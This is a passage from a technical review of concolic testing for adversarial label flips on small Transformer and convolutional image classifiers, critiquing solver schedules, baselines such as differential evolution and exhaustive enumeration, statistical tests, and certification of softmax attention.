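| Two layers, 1 | influence, early layers first | 8 of 29 | 19 | 472 |
| | influence, 30-second limit | 7 of 29 | 13 | 628 |
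| | FIFO | 11 of 29 | 303 | 561 |

Ranking by influence more than doubled the number of flips on the convolutional network but barely changed it on the single-layer Transformer with one pixel. In that one-pixel test, the influence-based order needed about half as many solver calls, but these counts may be unreliable because the FIFO row of the original table lists 526 unsatisfiable answers and only 321 solved path constraints. With two pixels, the two orders ran on different numbers of seeds, and FIFO's single success took only one solver call.

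The final layers of the two-layer model produce oversized path constraints, so the influence-based order was modified in two ways. The first schedule solves the smaller path constraints from early layers before those from later layers. The second keeps the order by influence but applies the 30-second limit on building a path constraint. They found 8 and 7 flips, respectively, compared with 11 for FIFO, but solved about 94% and 96% fewer path constraints per success.

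The two influence-based schedules made fewer solver calls than FIFO, but did not take proportionally less time. Successful attacks took 1.9 seconds per solved path constraint with FIFO, compared with 25 and 48 seconds with the influence-based schedules, including the tester's other work. Hong and colleagues give a similar explanation, that FIFO solves many small path constraints, some of which happen to flip the label, while the other schedules spend time on fewer and often larger ones.

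The averages suggest that FIFO found its flips by solving the shortest path constraints. On average, a successful attack ran the model seven times and recorded 11,219 path constraints, or about 1,600 per run, but solved only 303. A typical successful attack was therefore still solving the seed's path constraints, having started with the shortest, when it found the flip.

The time averages also cover different sets of seeds. Early-layers-first averaged 472 seconds per success and FIFO averaged 561, but FIFO succeeded on three more seeds. If those seeds were harder, they would have raised FIFO's average, even though early-layers-first failed to flip them. A fair comparison of speed would use only the seeds that both schedules flipped.

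Hong and colleagues recommend the early-layers-first schedule for finding a flip quickly, and either FIFO or the schedule with the 30-second limit for finding as many failures as possible within a time limit. The schedule with the 30-second limit is a surprising choice, since it found the fewest flips of the three. They also suggest combining schedules, for instance by starting with early layers first and switching to another order if two or three runs produce no flip. That would avoid using the whole time budget on a ranking that doesn't suit the seed.

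### The revised test on CIFAR-10

The revised version repeats the comparison on a two-layer Transformer for CIFAR-10, with 100 inputs, a one-coordinate budget and 1,800 seconds per attack. It also varies α. The table shows results for FIFO order, the two extremes of the priority formula and α = 0.6, which Hong and colleagues favour.

| Order | Label flips out of 100 | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 56 | 467.7 s |
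| α = 0, influence only | 40 | most attacks failed |
| α = 0.6, influence and path length | 60 | 230.1 s |
| α = 1, path length only | 60 | 238.5 s |

The paper's abstract attributes the rise in success from 56% to 60% and the 51% cut in median time to SHAP-based prioritization. The results for α = 1 do not support this. That setting gives the influence term zero weight, so it does not use SHAP, yet it finds as many flips as α = 0.6 and cuts the median time by 49%. Preferring short paths accounts for 229.2 of the 237.6 seconds that α = 0.6 saves over FIFO. Prioritizing by influence alone finds 16 fewer flips than FIFO.

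The case for α = 0.6 is that it succeeds as often as the path-length order, has a median time 8.4 seconds lower, and keeps influence in the ranking for models where it may help more. But the reported times exclude computing the SHAP values, which the path-length order doesn't need. If that takes more than 8.4 seconds per image, α = 0.6 is no longer faster. The difference is also small enough that it could be due to chance, especially if the same 100 inputs were used both to choose α and to measure how well it works.

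The four additional flips over FIFO are also weak evidence. Both orders ran on the same inputs, so the appropriate check is the exact McNemar test, which considers only the inputs on which the two orders disagree. If the orders were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The strongest possible result for α = 0.6 is that it flipped every input that FIFO flipped and four more, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. If it gained five inputs and lost one, the p-value is 0.22, and it rises further with more disagreements. The difference between 56 and 60 flips therefore cannot be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The same applies to FIFO's lead of three or four flips on the first version's two-layer model.

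The first version's result on the convolutional network is much stronger. If both orders ran on the same 99 images, 39 flips against 15 would give a p-value of about 0.0015 even if no image flipped under both orders, which is the least favourable case for the influence-based order.

The halved median time on CIFAR-10 does not show that a typical successful attack became twice as fast, because the median depends on a small part of the data. With 100 attacks, it lies between the 50th and 51st fastest. FIFO had 56 successes, so these two are among its seven slowest. With 60 successes, they are among the eleven slowest. Times usually rise steeply towards the end of such a list, so a few extra successes can lower the median considerably even if most attacks take as long as before. If FIFO had failed on seven more inputs, its median would have been the full 1,800 seconds.

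### Why short paths may work better than influential ones

A short path constraint is quicker to build and solve, and it restricts the solution less because it contains fewer guards. When only one coordinate may change, any solution is a new value of v, and the label depends on that value regardless of which guard produced it. Ten quick solutions from early guards may therefore be more useful than one slow solution from an influential guard.

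This doesn't fully explain why the path-length order did better than FIFO, which also starts with the shortest path constraints. Until the first satisfiable answer, the solver receives the same path constraints in the same sequence under both orders. Any difference in success must come later, when FIFO continues with the seed's longer path constraints and the path-length order also takes short ones from the new run. The benefit probably comes from using new inputs sooner.

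Ranking by influence alone tends to favour guards in layers with fewer neurons. The contributions in each layer add up to the same total, the class score on the seed minus its average on the background images, so the average contribution is larger when a layer has fewer neurons. In the first version's two-layer model, the first attention layer has 784 outputs and the second has 128, so the average signed contribution is about six times larger in the second. Guards in the second layer come after at least 1,566 others, and the first softmax makes their formulas inexact.

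The revised test's threshold on path length may exclude many guards of this kind, but the problem also occurs in the first layer. If the most influential row belongs to a pixel halfway down the image, its guards come after those of all the rows above. Since all guards in a row have the same influence, with α = 0 the tester has no reason to start with the one with the shortest path.

Both difficulties are smaller for the convolutional network. Each ReLU guard belongs to a single neuron, so SHAP can distinguish between guards, and without attention the formulas stay linear. This may be why influence helped so much more there. Keeping α at 0.6 and randomly shuffling the influence scores among the guards would directly measure their value for the Transformer. If the shuffled order found as many flips in the same time, the SHAP values would be contributing nothing on that model.

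## Measuring success and choosing a fair baseline

Comparing solving orders shows which one suits the concolic tester best, but a simpler search might outperform them all. A 60% success rate is hard to judge by itself. It could be excellent if only 62% of the seeds have a label flip within the budget, but poor if nearly all of them do and a method that needs little compute finds most of the flips.

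### The comparison on five models

For the main experiment in the revised version, Hong and colleagues attacked five models trained on CIFAR-10, including small Transformers and ResNet18. They used the first 100 test images on each model, with a one-coordinate budget and 900 seconds per attack. Of these 500 attacks, the concolic tester flipped the label in 300. The baseline was differential evolution, a search method that only runs the model and looks at its outputs, and it flipped 75. It succeeded in 11 attacks where the concolic tester failed, while the reverse happened in 236. The other counts follow by subtraction:

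| | Differential evolution: flip | Differential evolution: no flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concolic tester: flip | 64 | 236 | 300 |
| Concolic tester: no flip | 11 | 189 | 200 |
| Total | 75 | 425 | 500 |

The success rates are 60% (95% Wilson confidence interval 55.6–64.2%) and 15% (12.1–18.4%). These intervals treat the 500 attacks as independent, but each image appears five times, once per model. An image that is easy to attack on one model may be easy to attack on the others. In the worst case, the five results for an image would always agree, and the experiment would contain only 100 independent results. The intervals would then widen to 50.2–69.1% and 9.3–23.3%, which still don't overlap.

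The exact McNemar test on the paired counts, 236 against 11, gives a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰. Dividing both counts by five to allow for the repeated images leaves about 47 against 2, and the p-value is still below 10⁻¹¹. Chance therefore can't explain the gap. But a tiny p-value doesn't show that differential evolution was a strong baseline, because any sufficiently weak baseline would produce one.

The concolic tester also misses some flips that exist. In the paired counts, it found 64 of the 75 flips that differential evolution found, or 85%. It probably finds a smaller share of all existing flips, since those that a weaker search finds are likely to be easy to find.

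### How differential evolution searches

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) made differential evolution a familiar method for this kind of attack. Each candidate in the search specifies a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates and improves them over up to 100 rounds.

To create a new candidate, the method picks three existing ones at random and adds half the difference between two of them to the third. If their red values are 200, 120 and 80, the new red value is 200 + 0.5 × (120 − 80) = 220. The same calculation gives the position and the other colours. The method then compares each new candidate with one old candidate and keeps the one that gives the target class a higher probability. If there is no target class, it keeps the one that gives the true class a lower probability.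 A full search runs the network about 40,000 times and doesn't need its weights or gradients.

Su and colleagues attacked only images from the original CIFAR-10 test set that the networks classified correctly. Changing one pixel changed the predicted class for 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% of these images on three convolutional networks. The 15% in Hong and colleagues' experiment is lower, but they could change only one coordinate, which is one of a pixel's three colour values. The networks also differ, so it's unclear whether 15% is too low. The revised version doesn't give the number of candidates or rounds, so it's hard to tell how thorough the search was.

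Hong and colleagues report that differential evolution had stopped improving, which suggests that continuing the same runs would have gained little. But a fresh start with new random candidates could still succeed, because the search can stall before finding an adversarial input. As the surviving candidates become more alike, the differences between them shrink, and so do the changes in each new round. If all 400 candidates end up on the same pixel, every difference in position is zero and the search can never leave that pixel. Su and colleagues expect higher success rates from more rounds or a larger population.

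The two methods also differ in several ways. The concolic tester uses the model's weights, SHAP to pick a promising coordinate, and a solver to pick its value, while differential evolution uses only the model's outputs. The gap of 45 percentage points could come from any of these differences, so we can't attribute it to the solver, or to concolic testing in general, without further baselines.

### Attacks that use gradients

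A tester who has the model's weights can also compute gradients, so the natural baselines are white-box attacks, which use the model's internals. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) presents one that tries to change as few input values as possible. Like the concolic tester, it counts each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image separately.

Gradient methods need quantities that change smoothly, and the number of changed values doesn't. It jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value moves. Cinà and colleagues replace it with

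Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where δᵢ is the change to value i and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.01 then counts as 0.09, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.5 as almost exactly 1. The attack adds this sum, divided by the number of input values, to a loss that is zero once the model gives a wrong label. It then repeats three steps, up to 1,000 times:

1. Follow the gradient to reduce the total, keeping all values between 0 and 1.
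2. Reset every change smaller than a threshold to zero.
3. Raise the threshold if the image is currently misclassified, to get rid of more changes, and lower it otherwise.

On one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, this method succeeded on 76.53% of the test images by changing at most 24 values, and half the images needed no more than 11 changes. It took 0.73 seconds per image.

None of this shows how well the attack would do if it could change only one value. The smallest budget in Cinà and colleagues' tables is 24, and a method that starts by changing many values and then removes most of the changes may have no advantage when only one can remain. The attack would also need a small modification to measure label flips. Its loss uses the true label, so a misclassified seed counts as a success without any change. For a comparison with Hong and colleagues' results, the loss has to use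 the seed's predicted label instead.

When only one coordinate may change, the tester can use a much simpler gradient method. A single backward pass gives the gradient of the margin, the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up, for all 3,072 values. Multiplying each gradient by the largest useful change estimates how far that value alone could reduce the margin. For example, if a value is 0.2 and has a gradient of −3, raising it to 1 should reduce the margin by about 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Another value is 0.9 with a gradient of −5, but it can rise by only 0.1, for an expected reduction of 0.5. The first value is the better candidate despite its smaller gradient. The tester then runs the model on the best hundred candidates. The estimates may be far off for large changes, but checking each candidate takes only one run.

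A strong baseline does not need gradients either. *Sparse-RS* (2020) describes a random search attack, which proposes a random change to the current image and keeps it only if it improves the objective. The attack is easy to limit to one coordinate, since each proposal can pick a new value or move the change to another coordinate. In Cinà and colleagues' tests with 24 changed values, it succeeded on 72.51% of images on the CIFAR-10 network mentioned above, compared with 77.08% for their own attack. On one of the MNIST networks it was slightly ahead, with 98.92% against 98.11%. Hong and colleagues attacked different networks, but these results suggest that a search without gradients can be a far stronger baseline than a poorly tuned differential evolution.

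### Trying every possible change

For a one-coordinate budget on ordinary images, no clever search is needed at all. An 8-bit colour value has 256 levels, so it can change to 255 others. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives

3,072 × 255 = 783,360

possible images that differ from the seed in one number. The tester can run the model on all of them. A computer that classifies 871 images per second finishes within the 900 seconds that each attack had in the revised experiment.

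This speed is realistic for small models. The σ-zero test that took 0.73 seconds per image ran 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes for each image on an Nvidia A100, a fast graphics card. At that rate, 783,360 passes take just under five minutes. Attention over 1,024 tokens may be slower, and a cheaper card will be, but forward passes take less computation than backward ones, and the tester can use the original compiled model instead of the Python translation.

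The concolic tester searches a much smaller set because it fixes the coordinate before it starts. That coordinate has only 255 other storable levels, and checking them all takes about a tenth of a second at the same rate. The solver has 900 seconds to find a value on that coordinate that changes the predicted class.

Enumeration remains practical for slightly larger budgets as long as the coordinates are fixed in advance:

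| What may change in a CIFAR-10 image | Number of changed images | Time at 2,740 passes per second |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen coordinate | 255 | 0.1 seconds |
| Two chosen coordinates | 65,535 | 24 seconds |
| Any one coordinate | 783,360 | 4.8 minutes |
| Three chosen coordinates | 16.8 million | 1.7 hours |
| Any one pixel, all three colours | 17.2 billion | 73 days |
| Any two coordinates | 307 billion | 3.5 years |

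Hong and colleagues also allow at most one or two symbolic coordinates in their experiments on Transformers. On 8-bit images, concolic testing is therefore least needed at the budgets it can handle. A solver has a clearer advantage on inputs that can take far more values, such as sensor readings with many decimal places, because enumeration would have to skip most of those values.

Unlike the other baselines, enumeration also gives a complete list of the single-value changes that flip the label. An evaluator can use this list to measure SHAP's choice of coordinate separately from the solver's search. Suppose that 90 of 100 seeds have a flip somewhere among the 783,360 images, that 65 have one on the coordinate chosen by SHAP, and that the concolic tester finds 60 of those. SHAP's choice then succeeds on 72% of the seeds that can flip, and the solver succeeds on 92% of the seeds that have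 a flip on the chosen coordinate, so it would make sense to improve the choice of coordinate first. If the numbers were 62, 61 and 60 instead, the concolic tester would already be close to the best possible result.

### Random values on the selected pixel

In one control, Hong and colleagues tried random values on the pixel SHAP had selected, to separate the choice of pixel from the choice of value. The random values flipped the label in only 1% to 5% of cases, compared with 60% overall for the solver. This seems at first to be strong evidence for the solver.

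The strength of this evidence depends on how many random values they tried per image, and the revised version doesn't state that number. Suppose they tried one, 60% of the images have a flip on the selected coordinate, and the random value produces a flip in 1% to 5% of all images. Then, on the images that have a flip, between 1.7% and 8.3% of the values must produce one, or roughly 4 to 21 of the 255 levels. Trying every level would quickly find these flips, and even 50 random values would find most of them at the upper end of this range. The low success rate would then show only that trying one random value per image is a poor search method.

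If they instead tried 100 values per image, a 5% success rate would mean that each flip region covers less than 0.1% of the line, assuming the regions are equally wide on all images. That is under a quarter of the distance between two brightness levels. Random guessing would then rarely find a flip, and the solver would be doing something that simple methods can't. But most of the solver's flips would also fall between two levels and disappear when someone saves the image.

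Both readings fit the reported 1% to 5%. Trying all 255 levels on the selected coordinate would show which one is right.

Su and colleagues' paper is similarly ambiguous about how many attempts its baseline made. They compare differential evolution with a random search that changes one random pixel to a random colour. On a noisier version of CIFAR-10 from Kaggle, differential evolution succeeded on 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53% of images on three networks, compared with 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% for random search. They describe the random search as 100 attempts per image, yet also say that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. Succeeding on half the images on one network would make random search remarkably effective if it took 100 attempts, but not if it took 80,000.

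### Which seeds count

Hong and colleagues keep all of the first 100 test images, including those a model misclassifies, and don't report clean accuracy, the share of unmodified images a model classifies correctly. Small Transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 may misclassify many images.

Counting images the model already misclassifies can considerably change what a success rate means. If a model has 70% clean accuracy and 60 out of 100 images flip, the success rate on the 70 correctly classified images could be anywhere from 43% (30 of 70), if all 30 misclassified images flipped, to 86% (60 of 70), if none did. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because a model is often less certain about images it gets wrong, which makes those predictions easier to flip.

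Including misclassified seeds affects both searches in the paired comparison, so it doesn't by itself favour the concolic tester over differential evolution. It does matter when someone compares the 60% with a figure from another paper. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) uses the same differential evolution settings as the original attack but counts a success only if the model classified the unmodified image correctly. Su and colleagues included misclassified images in their Kaggle tests but excluded them from their tests on the original test set in the same paper. The success rate on one of the networks was 68.71% on the Kaggle images and 22.60% on the original test set. The Kaggle images also contain added noise and other alterations, so the choice of seeds explains only part of the difference.

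The simplest solution is to report one rate for correctly classified seeds and another for the rest. The first rate measures the success of attacks on a working classifier, and the two combined measure how stable the model's predictions are.

### The comparison with DeepConcolic

The first version of Hong and colleagues' paper compares its tool with an outside one, DeepConcolic, on the 678-parameter convolutional network for MNIST. The last column gives the number of seeds on which each tool flipped the label. This version of the paper doesn't use differential evolution.

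| Tool | Permitted change | Seeds flipped |
|---|---|---|
| PyCT, influence order | up to 8 pixels | 39 of 99 |
| DeepConcolic, L0 | up to 100 pixels | 94 of 100 |
| DeepConcolic, L∞ | all pixels, by up to 0.3 each | 1 of 100 |

The distance limits for DeepConcolic are those Sun and colleagues used in their own tests. Hong and colleagues cite these limits to explain the results, but the command they print for running the tool doesn't set one.

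The numbers 39, 94 and 1 can't be used to rank the tools, because each row allows a different set of images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so DeepConcolic's limit of 100 lets it change about an eighth of the image, while PyCT can change about 1%. DeepConcolic's higher L0 count is partly due to this looser limit, and Hong and colleagues show that its successful images are visibly damaged. DeepConcolic also took only roughly half a minute per image, while a successful PyCT attack took about ten minutes.

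The single success under L∞ has a different explanation. DeepConcolic searches for the closest image that activates its chosen neuron, so it usually stops far below the limit of 0.3, which is large enough to let every pixel change by 76 brightness levels. Hong and colleagues describe its L∞ images as almost indistinguishable from the seeds. One flip in 100 is therefore very weak evidence of how robust the network is to changes of up to 0.3.

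For a fairer comparison, the tester can count how many of DeepConcolic's 94 existing successful L0 images differ from the seed in at most eight pixels, and compare that count with PyCT's 39. The count may well be above zero, since Sun and colleagues found adversarial examples that changed a single pixel on their own MNIST network. Letting PyCT change 100 pixels instead would give the solver 100 unknowns. Filtering would still leave DeepConcolic at a disadvantage, because its search doesn't favor images with eight changed pixels over images with 80. A direct search for label flips within eight pixels, such as *Sparse-RS*, would be a better baseline.

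### When a larger budget lowers the success rate

A success rate depends on more than the model. On the first version's single-layer Transformer, the rate fell from 67 of 100 seeds with one pixel to 6 of 31 with two, probably because the search ran out of time. All the failed two-pixel runs seem to have hit the 3,600-second limit, whereas the failed one-pixel runs averaged 2,960 seconds, so at least some of them ended before the limit. The choice of the 31 seeds may also have contributed to the drop.

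The success rate is the share of seeds whose label can be flipped, multiplied by the share of those flips that the search finds. Letting the search change a second pixel can only raise the first share, but here it evidently lowered the second by much more. The same problem affects comparisons between models. If a deeper Transformer has a lower success rate than a shallow one, it may be more robust, or its formulas may take longer to solve.

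As expected, other attacks succeed more often when they can change more of the image. On one of Su and colleagues' networks, success rose from 68.71% with one pixel to 86.53% with three. On the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, Cinà and colleagues' attack succeeded on 76.53% of images with 24 changed values, 95.38% with 50 and 100% with no limit. The last figure is a useful check on the attack because, without a limit, the attacker could replace the seed with any other image, so a flip always exists unless the model gives every image the same label. An older attack in the same comparison, by Brendel and Bethge, reached only 14.70% without a limit because it often failed to find a starting point. It reached 100% on the same network when Cinà and colleagues started it from an image that the network already misclassified.

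A concolic tester can keep its success rate from falling as the number of pixels it may change grows, though it can't remove the limit on changed values. Before solving for two pixels, it can run the one-pixel search and keep every flip it finds, since changing one pixel is also allowed when the limit is two. On the 100 seeds of the first version, the success rate for "up to two pixels" would then be at least 67%. If both searches share one time limit, the one-pixel search has to come first.

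### What to report

The following details would let a reader judge a success rate and compare it with others:

- **Model:** its architecture, number of parameters and clean accuracy.
- **Seeds:** which images the tester used, with separate success rates for correctly and incorrectly classified ones.
- **Budget:** how many input numbers may change and within what range, whether a colour pixel counts as one number or three, and whether the result has to be a storable 8-bit image.
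- **Success:** whether the new label has to differ from the true label or from the prediction on the seed, and whether the original model confirmed the change.
- **Coordinates:** how the tester chose them, how many it tried per seed, and how long this took.
- **Effort:** the hardware, the time limit, the number of model runs and solver calls, and the share of failed searches that ran out of time.
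- **Baselines:** the settings, number of restarts and number of random draws for each, along with what it can see of the model. For a single 8-bit coordinate, one of the baselines should be all 255 other levels, and preferably all 783,360 single-value changes to a CIFAR-10 image.
- **Paired results:** how many seeds both methods flipped, how many only one of them flipped, and how many neither did, for each model separately.

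## What a found or missing label flip says about robustness

On the two-layer Transformer for CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues' concolic tester flipped the predicted label of 54 of the first 100 test images within 900 seconds each. Each flip shows that the model is not robust on that image. The other 46 searches found no flip, and what they show about the model depends on why they ended. The solver may have rejected every remaining path constraint, the time may have run out, or every input the solver found may have kept its label.

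### What a confirmed flip proves

A confirmed flip disproves local robustness at one seed, for every region that contains the changed input. If raising one value from 0.2 to 0.5 flips the label, the model is not robust at that seed under an L0 limit of 1 or more, or under an L∞ limit of 0.3 or more. The flip does not show whether smaller changes would also flip the label, or whether the model is robust on other images.

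The number of flipped seeds is a lower bound on how many seeds in the sample have a flip. We can combine several searches on the same seeds, because a flip counts no matter which method found it. Differential evolution flipped one image on which the concolic tester failed, so at least 55 of the 100 images have a flip. In another experiment on the same model and images, the tester had 1,800 seconds per image and flipped 60, which raises the bound to 60.

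The search found flips for 54 of the 100 images. If we treat those images as a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for how often the search would succeed on other images runs from 44% to 63%. The lower end is also a lower bound on how often a flip exists, but the upper end is not an upper bound on that rate, because the search can miss flips.

### Validating a candidate

The solver works with exact real numbers, while a deployed model receives an image file and computes with rounded numbers. A flip can disappear at any step in between, so a careful validation follows the same route:

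1. Convert the solution to the number format of the original model and run that model on it.
2. Round the changed value to the brightness levels just below and just above it, and run the model on both images.
3. Save the image in a lossless format, load it with the software used in deployment, and run the model again. A lossy format such as JPEG would alter other pixels too.
4. Record the margin, meaning the score of the new top class minus the score of the seed's class.

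Hong and colleagues confirm every flip on the original model. They report results for inputs between 0 and 1 and don't claim that the changed images are otherwise realistic, so some of the 54 flips may disappear in the second step.

A flip disappears in rounding if all the values that cause it lie between two adjacent brightness levels. If these values form a randomly placed interval of width w < 1/255, the interval contains a level with probability 255w, which is 51% for w = 0.002. It therefore makes sense to report the number of flips both before and after rounding.

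The margin indicates whether a flip will also occur on other machines. Processors and graphics cards may add long sums in different orders, so a flip with a margin of 0.000001 may occur on one and not the other, but these differences won't undo a flip with a margin of 2. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, can change the scores much more. A quantized model is a different function, so the tester must revalidate every flip on it.

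A candidate that keeps its label is very weak evidence of robustness, because it tests the model at only one point. It can still reveal a problem with the tool. If the translated model and the original both keep the seed's label, the solver has merely reached a branch that doesn't change the label. If only the translated model changes its label, the translation probably contains an error, unless the margin is tiny.

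### Unsatisfiable constraints, empty worklists and timeouts

An "unsatisfiable" answer rules out a path but does not rule out a different label. In the first attention layer, the answer is exact over the real numbers, so no permitted value of the chosen coordinate produces the requested guard outcomes. In later layers, it holds only for approximate formulas, because they treat the attention weights as constants. In both cases, the solver has not searched for a different label on the path that the seed already takes.

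The two-token model shows that a tester can explore every path and still miss a label flip. In the earlier version with a fixed score of 8.5 for the second class, the label changes at v ≈ 1.55. Suppose this version compares the class scores outside the code that PyCT tracks, and v ranges from 1 to 2 with a seed value of 2. Reversing the guard in row 0 requires v² < 1, and reversing the one in row 1 requires v < 1. Both path constraints are unsatisfiable, both answers are exact, and the worklist is empty after a single run. The tester misses the flip because both labels occur on the one path it ran.

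A timeout leaves even more open, since some paths remain unexplored. In Hong and colleagues' experiment with 1,800 seconds per image, every failed attack was a timeout. The 900-second experiment seems to have gone differently. Its attacks on the two-layer Transformer took 272 seconds on average. If all 46 failed attacks had run for the full 900 seconds, they alone would have brought the average to 414. At most 30 can have reached the limit, so at least 16 must have stopped earlier. The same calculation works for the other two Transformers:

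| Transformer | Flipped by the concolic tester | Flipped by either method | Failed concolic searches | Of these, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 46 | 49 | 54 | at least 2 |
| Two layers | 54 | 55 | 46 | at least 16 |
| Eight blocks | 40 | 44 | 60 | at least 24 |

Hong and colleagues don't explain the early stops. The worklists may have run empty, since a threshold on path length can remove the longer path constraints, but a crash or a lack of memory would have the same effect on the average. If the worklists ran empty, the tester had run out of short path constraints without exploring every path. The eight-block model had the fewest flips, but it also had the most searches that stopped early, so its lower count is only weak evidence that it is more robust.

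A failed search is stronger evidence of robustness when the search usually finds the flips that exist. Suppose 60 out of 100 seeds have a flip, and the search finds a flip for 85% of those seeds, or 51. Of the 49 seeds with no flip found, 9 have one that the search missed, so each still has an 18% chance of being vulnerable. If the search finds only half of the existing flips, the chance is 43%. A tester can estimate the search's detection rate by trying every possible one-value change on a few seeds.

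### When an empty worklist is a proof

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) sets out conditions under which an empty worklist proves that a network has no failures of a certain kind. The paper's tool, PyFair, also builds on PyCT. It looks for two inputs that differ only in protected attributes, such as gender or race, and receive different labels. In a small example where the first number is protected, changing the input from [0, 5] to [6, 5] changes the network's output from 0 to 1, so the network is unfair in this sense.

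PyFair combines two copies of the network into one because checking one person's data at a time can't cover everyone. Both copies receive the same unprotected attributes, but each has its own protected ones. A final step compares the two labels and outputs 1 if they differ. The original network has an unfair pair exactly when the combined network can output 1, so one search over it can cover all valid pairs.

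The proof requires formulas that exactly match the network's decisions and the range of valid inputs. The search also has to cover every feasible path and show that the output is 0 for every input that follows it. PyFair reports a run that reaches its time limit as inconclusive. The number of paths and the solver's running time severely limit these exhaustive searches.

Exact formulas are realistic for ReLU networks, which are linear on each path. A final sigmoid or softmax is not an obstacle, because the label depends only on which score is highest or whether a score passes a threshold, and the solver can check this on the scores before that function is applied. But a Transformer has softmax in the middle of the network, and everything after it depends on the actual attention weights.

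PyFair's proof also works because the comparison of labels is part of what the search explores. The toy search above had no such comparison. With Y₁ ≤ 8.5 as an additional condition, the formula from the run at v = 2 would give

2.958v + 4.042 ≤ 8.5,

or v ≤ 1.51. The solver might return v = 1.2, where the real Y₁ is 7.42 and the label changes. A concolic tester for Transformers could find more flips by adding this kind of guard. However, an "unsatisfiable" answer to it would still not be a proof, because the formula is only approximate.

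### Combining flips with certificates

A certifier can supply the missing upper bound on the number of vulnerable seeds. The concolic tester found flips for 54 of the 100 images. If a certifier proved 20 of the others robust, 26 would remain undecided, so between 54 and 80 of the images would be vulnerable. The 60 flips from the longer search would reduce the undecided group to 20 and narrow the range to 60–80. Using both tools also helps catch errors, because if an image were both flipped and certified, at least one of the tools would have to be wrong.

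Using either count to estimate a rate for similar images beyond the sample introduces sampling error. The lower ends of the 95% Wilson intervals for 54 flips and 20 certificates are about 44% and 13%, so the vulnerable share of similar images would be somewhere between 44% and 87%.

This calculation requires both tools to examine the same permitted changes. Many certifiers let every input value change by a small amount. A certificate for L∞ changes of up to 0.02 doesn't exclude a flip caused by raising one value by 0.5. A certifier could instead use the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all changes. Every one-coordinate change within the range 0 to 1 has an L1 distance of at most 1, so a certificate for L1 distance 1 would cover them all. It would also cover many other inputs, which might make the proof fail. The alternative is a separate proof for each of the 3,072 coordinates.

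Running the model on all 783,360 possible one-value changes to an 8-bit image would show whether any of them flips the label. Certifiers are more useful when there are too many permitted changes to try them all.

### How a certifier encloses attention

A certifier computes a range for each quantity in the network that is sure to contain it but may be too wide. Take the toy model again, with v between 0 and 2 and a fixed score of 6 for the other class. The real Y₁ never falls below 6.80, so the label can't change. A simple certifier would try to prove this as follows:

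1. The second token's score with the first is between 4.24 and 12.73, and its score with itself is always 8.49.
2. The second token's attention weight on the first is therefore between 0.014 and 0.986.
3. The first token's two value entries add up to 3v + 3, which is between 3 and 9. The second token's add up to 6.
4. The lowest output combines the weight 0.986 with the value 3, giving 0.986 · 3 + 0.014 · 6 + 1 ≈ 4.04.

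Since 4.04 is below 6, the proof fails even though the model is robust. The certifier combined a weight that occurs only at v = 2 with a value that occurs only at v = 0. Because such false alarms happen, a failed proof doesn't count as a flip.

The certifier can get tighter bounds by splitting the range. For v from 0 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 2, the same calculation gives lower bounds of 6.68, 6.25 and 7. All three are above 6, so they prove that the label is constant. But with hundreds of free inputs, the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

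Linear relaxation avoids some of this splitting by storing two linear functions of the inputs for each quantity, one that is never above it and one that is never below it. This preserves part of the connection between the weights and the values. To enclose the softmax, the certifier treats its exponentials, sum and division in turn. The exponential function curves upwards, so every tangent lies below it, and a chord, the straight line between two of its points, lies above it in between. For t between 0 and 1, this gives

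0.824 + 1.648t ≤ exp(t) ≤ 1 + 1.719t,

where the line on the left is the tangent at 0.5, with its coefficients rounded down, and the line on the right is the chord, with its slope rounded up. The chord is at most about 0.21 too high. Between 0 and 0.5, a new chord is at most about 0.04 too high, so narrower ranges make the enclosure much tighter. The certifier encloses the division and the products in a similar way, then combines all the bounds into a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over every other class. If this bound is positive, no input in the region changes the label.

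### Why the worst case is at a corner

Enclosing each part of the softmax separately adds unnecessary error. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve one part of the problem exactly. Suppose the certifier knows a range for each of the K scores in a row, from ℓⱼ to uⱼ, and the rest of the network multiplies the attention weights by fixed numbers cⱼ. The task is to find the smallest possible value of

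(c₁y₁ + … + c_K y_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K), where yⱼ = exp(sⱼ).

If only one score changes, this has the form (cⱼyⱼ + A)/(yⱼ + D), where A and D are constant. Its slope has the same sign as cⱼD − A, which doesn't depend on yⱼ, so the expression only rises, only falls or stays constant. Moving the score to one end of its range therefore never makes the result worse. Repeating this for every score leads to a corner of the box, where each score is at its minimum or maximum.

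A box with K scores has 2^K corners, but most of them can't be the minimum. The expression is a weighted average of the cⱼ, and raising a score pulls the average towards its cⱼ. At the minimum, the scores with the smallest cⱼ are therefore high and the others are low. After sorting by cⱼ, only the point where high changes to low is unknown, which leaves K + 1 corners to check.

For example, take three scores between 0 and 1 with c = (1, 2, 5). Raising none of them, the first, the first two or all three from 0 to 1 gives 2.667, 2.060, 2.044 and 2.667, so the exact minimum is 2.044. For a row with 1,024 tokens, the method compares 1,025 candidates instead of 2¹⁰²⁴ corners.

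Solving the softmax step exactly can greatly increase the share of images certified. On a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones using 16 image patches as tokens, standard linear relaxation with a method called CROWN certified 20.3% of correctly classified images for L∞ changes of up to 0.03. The exact softmax step raised that share to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. With so few images certified, the upper bound on vulnerability would be close to 100%, so even a certifier that solves the softmax step exactly may not resolve most of the undecided seeds.

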